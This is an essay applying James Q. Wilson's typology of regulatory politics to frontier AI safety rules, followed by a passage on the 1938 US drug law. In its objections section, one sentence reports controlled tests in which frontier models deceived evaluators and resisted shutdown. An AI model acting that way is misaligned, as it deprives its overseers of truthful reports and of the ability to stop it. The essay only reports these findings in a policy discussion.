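# James Q. Wilson's four kinds of regulatory politics and frontier AI safety rules

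## Wilson's four kinds of regulatory politics

James Q. Wilson (1931–2012) was an American political scientist who taught for many years at Harvard and wrote about bureaucracy, crime and political organizations. One of his best-known ideas was to classify government policies, especially regulations, by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. A cost or benefit is concentrated when it falls on a few firms or groups, each with enough at stake to organize. It is diffuse when it is spread over so many people that each has little reason to act. This gives four combinations, and Wilson argued that each produces its own kind of politics, with different participants and a different sort of law.

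A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Laws usually define the group by training compute and revenue. A frontier AI safety rule is a legal duty on these companies meant to prevent severe harm from their models. It might require a developer to write and publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess and reduce severe risks. California, New York and Illinois passed rules of this kind in 2025 and 2026. These rules appear to impose costs on a few companies for the benefit of everyone else, and Wilson thought proposals with that combination would normally fail.

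### The theory Wilson wanted to test

In the early 1970s scholars had two main explanations of why governments regulate business. The older one, the "public interest" theory, holds that governments regulate to protect the public when markets fail or firms abuse their position. Posner (1974) began a survey of the field, *Theories of Economic Regulation*, with this theory. The newer one came from economists at the University of Chicago. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, began by observing that the state can help or hurt any industry because it can prohibit, compel, tax and subsidize. Industries therefore have reason to seek that power. Stigler wrote that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit, a sentence that Carrigan and Coglianese single out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Most people now call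 this regulatory capture, though Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why an industry can win even when its customers heavily outnumber it. Suppose that each year a rule would cost each of five firms $40 million and save each of 100 million people $5, for a net gain of $300 million. Each firm can sensibly spend up to $40 million a year to kill the rule, and five firms can easily agree on how to split the lobbying bill. A citizen has only $5 at stake and little reason to spend even that, because one person's letter or donation hardly changes the outcome, and the $5 arrives anyway if other people do the work. Economists call this free riding. Melnick writes in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* that Olson's followers applied this reasoning to environmental law and concluded that lawmakers will hear too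 little from people who want clean air and a great deal from the few companies that pollute it.

Congress kept passing laws that capture theory ruled out. In the 1960s it enacted a series of consumer laws, on auto safety and other issues, over the objections of well-organized business groups. Capture theorists can respond by looking for a less obvious group that benefited, and sometimes there is one. The 1977 Clean Air Act, for example, required power plants to install scrubbers. Eastern producers of high-sulfur coal benefited from this requirement and had lobbied for it alongside environmentalists. Melnick accepts the example but argues that the coal producers could not have won without the environmentalists, and that the fact that a group benefited from a law does not show that the group got it passed.

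Wilson also objected to the logic of capture theory. If agencies can be captured, groups other than businesses should be able to capture them too. In the introduction to his 1980 book, in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he remarked that someone who expects airlines to capture the Civil Aeronautics Board should also expect professors to capture the National Science Foundation. The useful question is then which groups win under which conditions, which capture theory alone does not explain.

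### How the typology developed

Wilson started from the political scientist Theodore Lowi's 1964 argument that "policies determine politics", meaning that the kind of thing a government proposes to do settles who will fight over it and how. Lowi sorted policies by how the government coerces people. His categories were distributive, regulatory and redistributive, and he later added a fourth. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Sverker Gustavsson, 1980) gives a close account of Wilson's objections. Wilson found the categories hard to tell apart except in extreme cases, and he thought the predictions often failed. Lowi expected regulation to produce bargaining among interest groups, and it sometimes does, as when labor and management fight over what counts as an unfair labor practice. But in many regulatory disputes the organized groups are hardly active, or they are active and lose.

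In the last chapter of *Political Organizations* (1973), Wilson kept Lowi's insight but replaced his categories with the distribution of costs and benefits. He also distinguished between adopting a new policy and amending an old one, which is important for later cases. The fight over a new policy is partly about whether the government should be involved. Once a law exists, people soon take the government's involvement for granted and argue over details. For example, the debate over Social Security in the 1930s was about whether the federal government should support the old at all, but now it is about how to keep the program solvent.

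The typology next appeared in a 1974 essay for the Brookings Institution. Paul Quirk, then Wilson's research assistant, recalls in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* that in the summer of 1972 Wilson sent him to the library to write short memos on the origins of each major federal regulatory agency, covering the perceived problem and who supported and opposed the program. Wilson did not tell him why, and Quirk found out only when he read the draft essay, which used the cases to present the four types. Quirk admired the method, since an assistant who does not know the theory cannot slant the memos to fit it.

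Wilson then had his students study agencies firsthand. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* gives the purpose as testing capture theory and similar economic accounts. The resulting book, *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), has chapters on nine regulatory programs and a closing chapter in which Wilson gave the four types their current names. But Wilson admitted that he had chosen the agencies according to "no particular plan", and DeLong's review of the book, *Models of Regulation* (1982), judged the individual chapters too unsystematic to convince a reader who was not already inclined to agree. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) extended the scheme from the passage of laws to the daily work of agencies. Reason's *Getting Down to Details* describes that book as built mainly from two-by-two tables of the outside interests an agency faces.

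### The four types

| | Diffuse benefits | Concentrated benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Diffuse costs** | Majoritarian politics. Example: Social Security | Client politics. Example: state licensing of plumbers and barbers |
| **Concentrated costs** | Entrepreneurial politics. Example: limits on industrial air pollution | Interest-group politics. Example: rules on unfair labor practices |

Client politics fits Stigler's theory best. A small group stands to gain a lot, while everyone else will pay a little, usually without noticing, so the group organizes and meets no organized opposition. Wilson's 1975 essay *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* gives the example of occupational licensing. By 1952 an American needed a license to practice any of more than 75 occupations, and the people who awarded the licenses mostly worked in the occupation already. Wilson thought they sincerely believed, though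 on little evidence, that keeping others out was good for the public. According to Gustavsson's summary of the 1974 essay, the beneficiaries of such a policy try to limit competition and stay out of the news, because publicity might provoke organized opposition from the people who are paying. If a controversy does break out, they defend the arrangement as a safeguard against fraud or danger.

In interest-group politics, both sides have enough at stake to organize. They fight in public, look for allies and go to court. The result resembles a contract that sets out each side's rights, and neither side can count on controlling the agency permanently, because the other keeps trying to renegotiate. Wilson read the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which created the first major federal regulatory commission, partly as an example of this kind of politics. He pointed out that railroads and shippers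 were each divided over the bill, and that the act as passed outlawed the price-fixing pools the railroads had been trying to hold together. Both points count against some historians' description of the act as a cartel that the railroads obtained for themselves.

When costs and benefits are both diffuse, no group has much reason to form on either side. Social Security, for example, taxes a very large share of the population and pays benefits to a very large share. Such proposals go forward if most people, or most of their leaders, come to believe in them, and the argument tends to be about ideology and the proper scope of government. Wilson called this majoritarian politics and left it out of the 1974 study.

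That leaves the combination of diffuse benefits and concentrated costs.

### How an entrepreneurial law passes

Without someone to champion it, a proposal of this kind fails. Its opponents are few, well informed and already organized, while the people it would benefit may not know who they are. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on Wilson's types, gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who cannot form an association because they don't yet know they will be victims. The American system of government adds to the difficulty, because a bill has to get through committees, two chambers and a president or governor, and an organized opponent can stop it at any one of those points.

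Someone therefore has to work to win a policy for people who are not organized and will not act for themselves. This person, called a policy entrepreneur, may be a legislator, official, journalist or advocate. The political scientist John Kingdon gave policy entrepreneurs a central role in his *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his account, they put in time, reputation and sometimes money, keep a proposal ready, and wait until politicians are willing to consider it. Melnick notes in a review of later scholarship that entrepreneurs in Congress have usually worked in alliance with public interest groups.

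The entrepreneur's first job is to get the public to care about a problem, or to persuade legislators that the public could come to care. This is easier after a focusing event, which is a sudden, widely known harm or near-harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. Kingdon used the term loosely. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined it more strictly, requiring that the public and officials learn of the event at practically the same time, as they do with an oil spill. A scandal is somewhat different because it is a disclosure of wrongdoing that may be years old. Either can make millions of people care for a few weeks about something they had ignored.

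The public need not care for long, and sometimes it need not be roused at all. The political scientist Douglas Arnold, as Melnick explains, based this argument on Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate of the 1960s. Nader labeled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer instead of organizing consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. The press reported the labels, and challengers used them at election time. After Nader had roused the public this way several times, the label alone was enough to worry a legislator. An entrepreneur with such a record does not need a new disaster for each bill.

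Next, the entrepreneur has to put the opponents on the defensive. Wilson observed that campaigns of this type look for an "evil" and try to identify it with a particular company or victim. Politicians have much to gain from joining in and little to lose. The same process discourages bargaining, because softening the bill would "sacrifice the capacity of the bill to mobilize support by its moralistic appeal", as Gustavsson quotes him. Wilson therefore predicted that the campaign would shape the law's remedy as much as any analysis of the problem would. He meant this as a criticism, and The Regulatory Review's memoir describes his interest in the sometimes irrational and destructive side of entrepreneurial politics.

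Finally, the entrepreneur ties the bill to something that almost everyone already values, such as health, safety or clean air. An industry that disputes the cost of a pollution standard would still find it hard to oppose clean air itself.

### Whether Wilson thought scandal or crisis necessary

Wilson's own claim is slightly weaker than the version readers often remember, in which a law of this kind passes only when an entrepreneur exploits a scandal or a crisis.

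In the closing chapter of the 1980 book, Wilson comes closest to saying that such a law needs a scandal or crisis. He writes that it requires a skilled entrepreneur who can mobilize latent public feeling, put the opponents on the defensive and associate the bill with widely shared values. He mentions scandal and crisis in parentheses after the first item, as ways to mobilize that feeling. Grammatically, only the entrepreneur is required, but Wilson names no other way to mobilize the public, so a reader could fairly conclude that a scandal or crisis is necessary too.

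That reading is hard to sustain because three of his other writings treat crisis as one of several routes to new policy. In 1973 he traced the changes of opinion behind important new policies to "dramatic or critical events", extraordinary leadership, new political elites and ideas that build up through the mass media. In his 1974 summary of the public interest theory, legislators act because of a dramatic crisis or a broad social movement. In the 1975 essay, which deals with new programs of every type, he wrote that they pass with little notice, at a time of crisis or through an unusually large majority, and otherwise need arguments from the public interest.

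The plainest statement that government can act without a crisis is in the American government textbook that Wilson wrote with his former student John DiIulio. The edition published after Wilson's death as Cengage Learning's *The Study of American Government* (2017) acknowledges that events can prompt action, such as when a mine disaster leads to mine safety laws or hijackings lead to airport searches. But it says government sometimes takes on new business "without any crisis or widespread public demand", and gives the example of the 1966 auto safety law, a standard case of entrepreneurial politics. Highway deaths per mile had been falling over the long run. The chapter explains such laws by pointing to small groups, government institutions, the press and the states, and notes that beliefs among people in key positions had changed. The example calls for caution because the passage rules out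 a crisis and widespread public demand but does not mention scandal.

Wilson treats a shock as almost indispensable only for breaking up an arrangement that already serves a client. He wrote in 1975 that such arrangements perpetuate themselves "in the absence of some crisis or scandal" because the client cares intensely about them and its critics care only a little.

The popular version therefore makes a stronger claim than Wilson did. A law that passed with an entrepreneur but without a scandal or crisis would refute the popular version and do little damage to his. A law that passed against organized opposition without an entrepreneur would be a problem for both. A scandal also doesn't guarantee a change in policy. Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, who study public reactions to corporate misconduct, find that scandals can often mobilize people against big business, but the Niskanen Center's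 interview with them, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, describes outrage as having a mixed record of changing policy, especially in the United States.

### After the law passes

The contest continues after a law passes. In a 1955 study of regulatory commissions, Marver Bernstein described what usually happens next. A burst of public agitation produces a law and an agency with a crusading spirit. Public attention then moves elsewhere, leaving the agency alone with the firms it regulates. The agency settles into routine, avoids conflict and eventually surrenders to the firms.

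Wilson agreed that regulatory capture was a danger but did not think it was inevitable. As he explains in *Bureaucracy*, an agency created through entrepreneurial politics faces a hostile, organized interest every working day, while the movement that created it may have dispersed. The firms also hold much of the information the agency needs. To avoid capture, the agency must find other allies, and whether it can depends on the availability of lasting advocacy groups, sympathetic legislators and their staff, judges, and reporters.

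The reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew Bernstein's argument and wrote their statutes to prevent the outcome he predicted. Environmental laws set detailed rules and strict deadlines, let citizens sue, and provided for close review by the courts. Melnick judges that this largely worked, since the Environmental Protection Agency stayed adversarial toward industry and its rules grew stricter over time. He credits the drafting only in part, because it had also become easier for entrepreneurs to work through Congress, the courts and the press. The environmental groups also survived, which Olson's theory gives little reason to expect. Wilson attributed this to people's willingness to join some organizations for the sake of a cause, a motive he called a purposive incentive. One Sierra Club staff member, asked how the club could compete with well-paid industry lobbyists, called the lobbyists mercenaries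 and described the club's own people as "true believers".

Wilson never offered the four types as a complete theory because of motives like these. He thought a single explanation of regulatory politics was "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease". Inside agencies, he and his coauthors repeatedly encountered professional norms. Lawyers, economists and engineers have different ideas of good work, and some officials care more about their profession's opinion than about the agency or the industry. Officials also fear disaster and ridicule. DeLong reports Wilson's view that the many rules critics attribute to empire-building are more often defensive, written to cover every remote contingency before it becomes a scandal.

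Ideas also influence regulation. Wilson wrote that when an agency has a choice, its decisions will reflect "what its executives learned in college a decade or two earlier". DeLong adds that people learn theories of regulation in college too. Capture theory had changed the regulatory politics of the 1960s and 1970s, and DeLong expected Wilson's table to do the same one day.

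## Where a frontier AI safety rule falls in the table

A typical frontier AI safety rule requires a developer to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the government, and let an outside auditor check whether the developer follows the framework. Where such a rule falls in Wilson's table depends on who would pay for it and who would gain.

Developers must pay staff to write the framework and run the tests, lawyers to check what they publish, and an auditor. They may also have to delay a release or disclose something a competitor can use. Only a few companies train models capable enough for the rule to cover, and each can estimate its own costs fairly well. The benefit is a lower chance of a severe accident or attack, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid. Nearly everyone shares in that benefit, but nobody can identify their own share, because no one learns who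 would have been hurt in a disaster that did not happen.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight developers each spend $10 million a year to comply with the rule, or $80 million in total. Suppose also that the rule lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points. The expected benefit is $1 trillion × 0.0001, or $100 million a year, which is about 30 cents for each of 330 million residents.

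The rule is worth having because its benefits to the country exceed its costs by $20 million a year. But by Olson's reasoning, only the developers have a financial reason to lobby, since each has $10 million a year at stake and each resident has less than the price of a stamp. Because the benefits are diffuse and the costs are concentrated, the rule falls under entrepreneurial politics.

An asteroid strike is also very unlikely but would do enormous harm, and few people lobby for protection against it. Yet *Assessing the Lay of the Land* classes asteroid defense as majoritarian politics, because nobody is organized against it either. No company makes money from asteroids. An AI safety rule is harder to pass because the danger comes from a product, and the companies that sell it would pay for the precautions.

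### How the placement changes with the assumptions

The placement depends on the developers bearing the cost. Suppose instead that the public bears the whole $80 million because useful models arrive later. The cost is then about 24 cents per resident, against a benefit of 30 cents. Neither side has much reason to organize, and the politics becomes majoritarian, with an argument about whether the country should move fast or carefully.

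Many opponents of regulation describe the cost this way. President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that regulation could lose the United States its technological lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, a pollster that favors safety rules, summarizes the opponents' case similarly in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026): premature rules would forfeit broad economic gains and give ground to China. If the opponents are right, the costs of a rule that seems to burden eight companies would fall on everyone.

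The public does not seem to see it that way. In the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults chose "too quickly" and 2% chose "too slowly". People who want AI to advance more slowly may not regard slower products as a cost. Developers would also lose sales from any delay, so they would keep lobbying, and a company that opposes a rule has a reason to present its own costs as the nation's. The majoritarian reading therefore describes one of the opponents' arguments more accurately than it describes who takes part in the fight.

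A rule's place in the table also depends on whether it regulates models or uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, advocates of regulating models argue that their approach concentrates the burden on developers and leaves users free to apply the technology as they like. A law on uses spreads the compliance work over every business that adopts AI. A legislator's choice between these approaches therefore affects how many opponents the bill will have and how much each will care.

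Next, suppose that the rule costs every company $10 million whatever its size. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.05% of it, while one with $50 million would pay a fifth. If the rule drove away enough small competitors to bring each large developer $15 million in extra business, the large developers would gain from it and would lobby in favor. The losers would be customers paying slightly higher prices and startups that nobody has founded yet, neither of which can organize. This is client politics. (If the small competitors already exist and have a trade association, it is interest-group politics.)

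The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI safety rules are especially prone to this outcome. It borrows the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory of regulation, named after two groups that supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. In the AI version, sincere safety advocates provide the public justification and the largest developers profit. In *Regulating AI* (2025), the economist Steven Callander describes a related danger, that the first companies in a market are also the first to gain political influence and can use it to lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach and hold back later rivals. A law looks less like client politics when it exempts small developers, as laws with a revenue threshold do, and more like it when it requires expensive procedures that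 the leaders already follow. That last concern is relevant to Illinois's 2026 audit law.

Finally, suppose that the eight developers still pay but that wealthy donors give safety groups enough money to hire lobbyists and run advertisements. Both sides are now organized, and the contest looks like interest-group politics. There is evidence for this reading. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, described two coalitions that formed around SB 1047, a California safety bill that failed in 2024. Supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Critics ranged from academics who favor open-source software to smaller AI companies, and they mostly stayed opposed after the bill's backers made concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective the next time because they already knew one another. Money has since arrived on both sides. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group called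 Public First Action to counter a super PAC aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. (A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.)

But funding advocates does not make the benefit itself concentrated. A donor to a safety campaign gets the same 30 cents as everyone else and gives for the sake of the cause, so on a strict reading of Wilson's table the campaign is still entrepreneurial. A developer may be different, because if one company's model caused a disaster, the others could lose customers and investors too. With the invented numbers, a developer that stood to lose $100 billion in such a disaster would gain $10 million a year from the rule, exactly what it pays to comply, and one with more to lose would come out ahead. Such a company would have a concentrated interest in regulating its rivals even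 if it had no hope of shutting them out of the market, though outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from a bootlegger.

The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology company founder, defends the entrepreneurial reading. It argues that the industry is organized at every stage of lawmaking and the public is not. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk from AI, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. The entrepreneurial reading seems the right starting point for a typical rule. The safety groups have money and staff, but they have few members and cannot deliver many votes.

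### Objections to the typology

Peter Schuck, a law professor, reviewed Wilson's book in 1981 and considered the four types its most distinctive contribution to regulatory theory. But according to DeLong, Schuck also asked what happens in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed, a question DeLong thought crucial.

Frontier AI seems to be a case of this. Nobody can measure the 0.01 percentage points in the example. If the true figure were 0.005, the benefit would fall to $50 million and the rule would not be worth its $80 million cost. But this uncertainty affects the rule's merits much more than its politics. Even if the rule lowered the chance of disaster by a full percentage point, it would be worth only about $30 a year to each resident, and few people would travel to the state capital for that. The type of politics changes when people learn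 something about who the victims would be. For instance, if experts came to expect AI-assisted attacks mostly on hospitals, hospital associations would have good reason to lobby.

Uncertainty does help opponents, because they know their costs and supporters can only estimate the benefits. Leicht points out that rules for technology that does not exist yet impose reporting duties and paperwork at once, while nobody's life becomes noticeably better. Advocates can compensate by describing the danger vividly, but they lose credibility if it does not appear. Writing in December 2024, Leicht thought this had happened with AI-assisted pathogens, when evidence suggested that the models of the time posed less biological risk than some officials had come to believe. By June 2026, according to the AI Policy Institute, proponents were also pointing to controlled tests in which frontier models deceived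 evaluators and resisted shutdown, so their case depended less on forecasts than it had before.

Waiting for better evidence can also make a rule politically harder to pass. Callander argues that governments learn about a technology's harms mostly by watching people use it, but wider use also makes the industry richer and more influential. By the time officials know which rule they want, the companies may be strong enough to block it. As a warning, he cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. He suggests, among other things, giving a dedicated agency authority over AI before the industry is powerful enough to prevent it. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI describe the same dilemma but note that safety and innovation are only sometimes in conflict. Incident reporting may be one of the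 easier cases, since it places a fairly small burden on developers and produces information that regulators lack.

The Princeton political scientist Charles Cameron makes a more basic objection in *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, arguing that Wilson sorted policies by the wrong thing. Cameron says the distribution of costs and benefits is "highly malleable and reflects the underlying politics", so it cannot be the independent cause of those politics. He keeps Wilson's four names but assigns them according to which side is organized. He defines an organized group as one that understands its interests, has a practical program, can act together, and can reward or punish politicians. The National Rifle Association meets this definition, but the Occupy Wall Street movement of 2011 did not because its members, though intensely committed, never agreed on a program.

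AI legislation supports much of this objection. Legislators hear from companies before deciding how large a company must be for a rule to apply, how high the fines are and whether audits are compulsory. Raising the revenue threshold can spare a company the costs of a rule, and perhaps end its opposition. Cameron calls a deliberate change in the lineup of groups "judo politics". One of his examples is Representative Henry Waxman, who helped people with rare diseases organize to lobby for government support of drugs whose market was too small to be profitable.

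Still, legislators cannot distribute the costs of an AI rule however they like. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, whatever a statute says, and future victims of an AI disaster cannot identify themselves. Politics also shapes organization at least as much as it shapes costs. In Cameron's scheme, an entrepreneur who succeeds by organizing supporters has turned the contest into interest-group politics. Cameron accepts this, and suggests that many apparent successes of entrepreneurial politics perhaps belong in that category. But if every success moves to another category, entrepreneurial politics fails by definition, and no one can test Wilson's claim about how such laws pass. It is better to record costs and organization separately, both as they stood before the campaign began.

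Gunnar Trumbull, a professor at Harvard Business School, disputes the premise that diffuse interests usually lose. In *Strength in Numbers*, Trumbull (2012) uses case studies from several countries and industries to argue that they win quite often. He thinks the hard part of influencing policy is convincing legislators that a demand is legitimate, and that organization matters less. Activists, companies and regulators form what he calls legitimacy coalitions around a story that connects their aims to the public interest, such as protection from harm. He finds industry weaker than people commonly think in areas including American drug regulation.

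Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) reproduces four reasons that the writer Jonathan Rauch drew from Trumbull's book. The public trusts weak groups more because they seem less self-interested. Ideology motivates people as well as money does. Politicians and officials can take up a cause without waiting for anyone to organize, as Franklin Roosevelt did when he started federal pensions before retirees thought of themselves as a political group. A diffuse interest can also ally with a concentrated one.

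A reviewer in *Political Science Quarterly* agreed that diffuse interests win more often than a simple capture model predicts, but thought Trumbull had misread Olson. Olson accepted that large groups form. He asked why so many do when self-interest alone predicts they won't, and looked for the answer in private rewards for members or in ideology and social ties. Trumbull's evidence also weakens Wilson's account less than the simple version of Olson's, because an official who takes up the cause of people who have not organized is a policy entrepreneur in Wilson's sense.

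For AI, the argument about legitimacy can favor either side. Developers start with little public trust. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. That should help the safety groups, and an alliance with a large developer gives them money and expertise. But their advantage came from seeming disinterested, and the alliance weakens that impression. According to Leicht, opponents had already attacked some evaluation requirements as regulatory capture because they resembled the leading developers' own safety plans. Trumbull's theory implies that a safety rule could still pass without a scandal, if a legislator takes it up and other legislators find the case for it more credible than the industry's.

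### What voters want and how much they care

Polls in 2025 and 2026 found large majorities in favor of AI safety rules. The questions closest to the typical rule come from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), based on a July 2026 survey of 1,690 adults. In that survey, 89% supported requiring companies to disclose the safety-test results of their most powerful systems, 89% supported independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. Respondents were more skeptical of rules drafted by the industry, which 43% thought mainly benefit the companies and 9% thought mainly protect the public.

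Support for safety tests holds up even when poll questions describe a tradeoff. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred speed. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a May 2026 Fox News poll in which 80% of registered voters, including 77% of Republicans, put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Change Research found that voters generally choose rules when the alternative is keeping the American lead in AI.

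The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a different method, giving respondents background on a proposal before asking for their recommendation. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that 80% of a national sample favored a federal agency to oversee AI, including 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. It also found that 78% favored government tests, and 74% favored audits, for AI that makes important decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Those two results are less relevant to frontier models, since many AI programs that screen loan applications are very different from them.

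Democrats and Republicans agree less on whether the government has done enough so far. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said it had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Democrats were more likely to say too little (77%) than Republicans (53%).

Very few people vote based on AI. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026), 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress, while 15% chose government corruption. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters in July which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear in the published results. After the November elections, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, again at 1%, as Mills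 (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Part of the contrast comes from the wording of the questions. If voters can name only the single most important issue, nobody will name one that ranks fifth on everybody's list. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that, when asked directly, 81% of voters called it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But a legislator deciding how to vote has little to fear from an issue that ranks fifth. Callander notes that politicians can ignore a voter's opinion on an issue that will neither change the person's vote nor prompt them to get involved in some other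 way. A legislature could go years without requiring safety disclosures, despite the 89% who support them.

People do organize when they have a lot at stake, as the opposition to data centers shows. Residents near a proposed site may face higher electricity bills, water shortages and constant noise, so the cost falls on a particular community. More than 800 local groups in 49 states have organized against data center projects, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. One petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures, about six times the attendance at PauseAI's largest protest, and stopped the project. In November 2026, Mills reports, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that big majorities of voters opposed a data center in their community.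 As Olson's theory would predict, the same people who give almost no political weight to AI in general will organize against a building that raises their electricity bill.

A British experiment suggests that safety advocates may make the problem worse by choosing the most remote harm. According to the forum post, in March 2026 the Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction 14. The result may not carry over to the United States, and people willing to act on electricity use may not support safety frameworks. In the *Newsweek* webinar that Mills covers, Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, said he was wary of treating opposition to data centers as a national mandate.

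Most of the public already agrees with safety rules but pays little attention to them, so a policy entrepreneur only needs to convince legislators that voters might start to care.

### Questions to ask about each law

Wilson's claim is about how laws pass, so polls and invented examples cannot settle it. The same six questions can be asked of any safety law, old or new:

- Who paid? The answer should cover the number of companies and the size of the burden relative to their revenue. If customers or small rivals bore most of the cost, the law was not a case of entrepreneurial politics.
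- Who gained? Besides the public, this may include large companies that wanted to burden their competitors, or firms that sell audits.
- Who was organized on each side before the campaign began? A group that the entrepreneur created later is a result of the campaign.
- Who acted as entrepreneur? Voting for a bill or signing it is not enough.
- What event helped? There is nearly always some recent bad news about an industry, so a historian can find a scandal to go with almost any law. An event counts only if it came before the decisive vote and seems to have changed something, for example by reviving a stalled bill. Timing matters because, as *Assessing the Lay of the Land* explains, opponents usually respond to a shock by calling for more study until the public loses interest.
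- What did the supporters concede? A bill may pass without a scandal because its sponsors removed the parts that companies minded most. In that case the costs were no longer high enough to provoke a serious fight, and the law's passage is weak evidence against the claim that costly rules need a scandal or crisis.

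## The drug safety laws of 1938 and 1962

Congress rewrote federal drug law in 1938 and 1962, each time soon after the public learned that a medicine had killed or disabled many people. The 1938 law required a manufacturer to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the 1962 law also required proof that the drug worked. In each case, a reform bill had already been in Congress for more than a year when the disaster became widely known. That timing weakens the two laws as evidence for the popular version of Wilson's claim, although conventional histories of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attribute both laws to the disasters, according to Melnick (2011), in *Power to the People or to the Professionals*.

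A crisis can get such a bill passed when it would otherwise have failed. It can also strengthen the bill by restoring or tightening the duties its sponsors had asked for, or shift the bill to a different problem from the one its sponsors set out to address. The claim that costly safety rules need a crisis is about whether they pass. A crisis may still greatly alter a law that would have passed in some form anyway.

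### The food and drug bills of 1933 to 1937

The 1906 food and drug law banned adulterated and mislabeled products, and the FDA enforced it by acting against products already on sale. The agency had little power over patent medicines. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the law did not cover claims that a medicine cured a disease. Congress responded with an amendment, which the economist Marc Law says had little effect because the government had to prove that the seller intended fraud. The maker of Banbar, a horsetail-weed extract sold as a treatment for diabetes, was acquitted under this test.

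In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Roosevelt's approval for a new law. FDA officials and government lawyers wrote the bill with a few outside advisers, including the law professor David Cavers, who later recounted the campaign in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill that June and later admitted he had not read all of it. The bill would have extended federal control to cosmetics and advertising, required drug labels to disclose formulas, and let the secretary of agriculture set quality grades for food.

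The costs fell on three industries that together produced about $10 billion in goods a year. Most of the firms were small or medium-sized, but they had trade associations, and almost every House member had some of these firms in their district. Publishers also opposed the bill because they feared losing advertising, and Cavers blamed that fear for the near silence of the press. *The New York Times* apparently put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

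Most of the public that stood to benefit did not know the bill existed. National women's organizations worked for it throughout, so its supporters were partly organized before the crisis. Consumers Research, a more militant group, attacked the compromises and convinced many liberals that the bill was no longer worth supporting. Some of the better manufacturers could also have gained from rules that drove out shoddy competitors, but Cavers judged that they feared the new burdens more.

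The campaign for the 1938 law was close to Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, and several of the entrepreneurs worked inside the government. Federal law barred the FDA from spending money to influence Congress, so the agency assembled an exhibit of harmful and fraudulent products that it had little or no power to remove from sale. A reporter who visited the exhibit with Eleanor Roosevelt called it an "American Chamber of Horrors", according to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018). Ruth Lamb, an FDA employee, used the name as the title of a book that helped win over women's groups.

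Copeland, meanwhile, made concessions. He dropped the food grades in 1934, which satisfied many of the publishers. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to limit the FDA to one seizure of a mislabeled product, unless the product was imminently dangerous. Cavers pointed out that a useless influenza remedy could then stay on sale through an epidemic while a court considered the single case. The 1936 bill failed because the House and Senate, which had each passed a version, could not agree on whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should police advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House had not acted on it when the deaths began that fall.

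Even so, Cavers thought there was "seldom reason to doubt" that Congress would eventually pass some kind of law. The companies depended on a good name built through years of advertising, and if they killed the bill, customers might conclude that they could not withstand regulation. Another campaign would also have followed. The companies therefore tried to get a weak law instead of none.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

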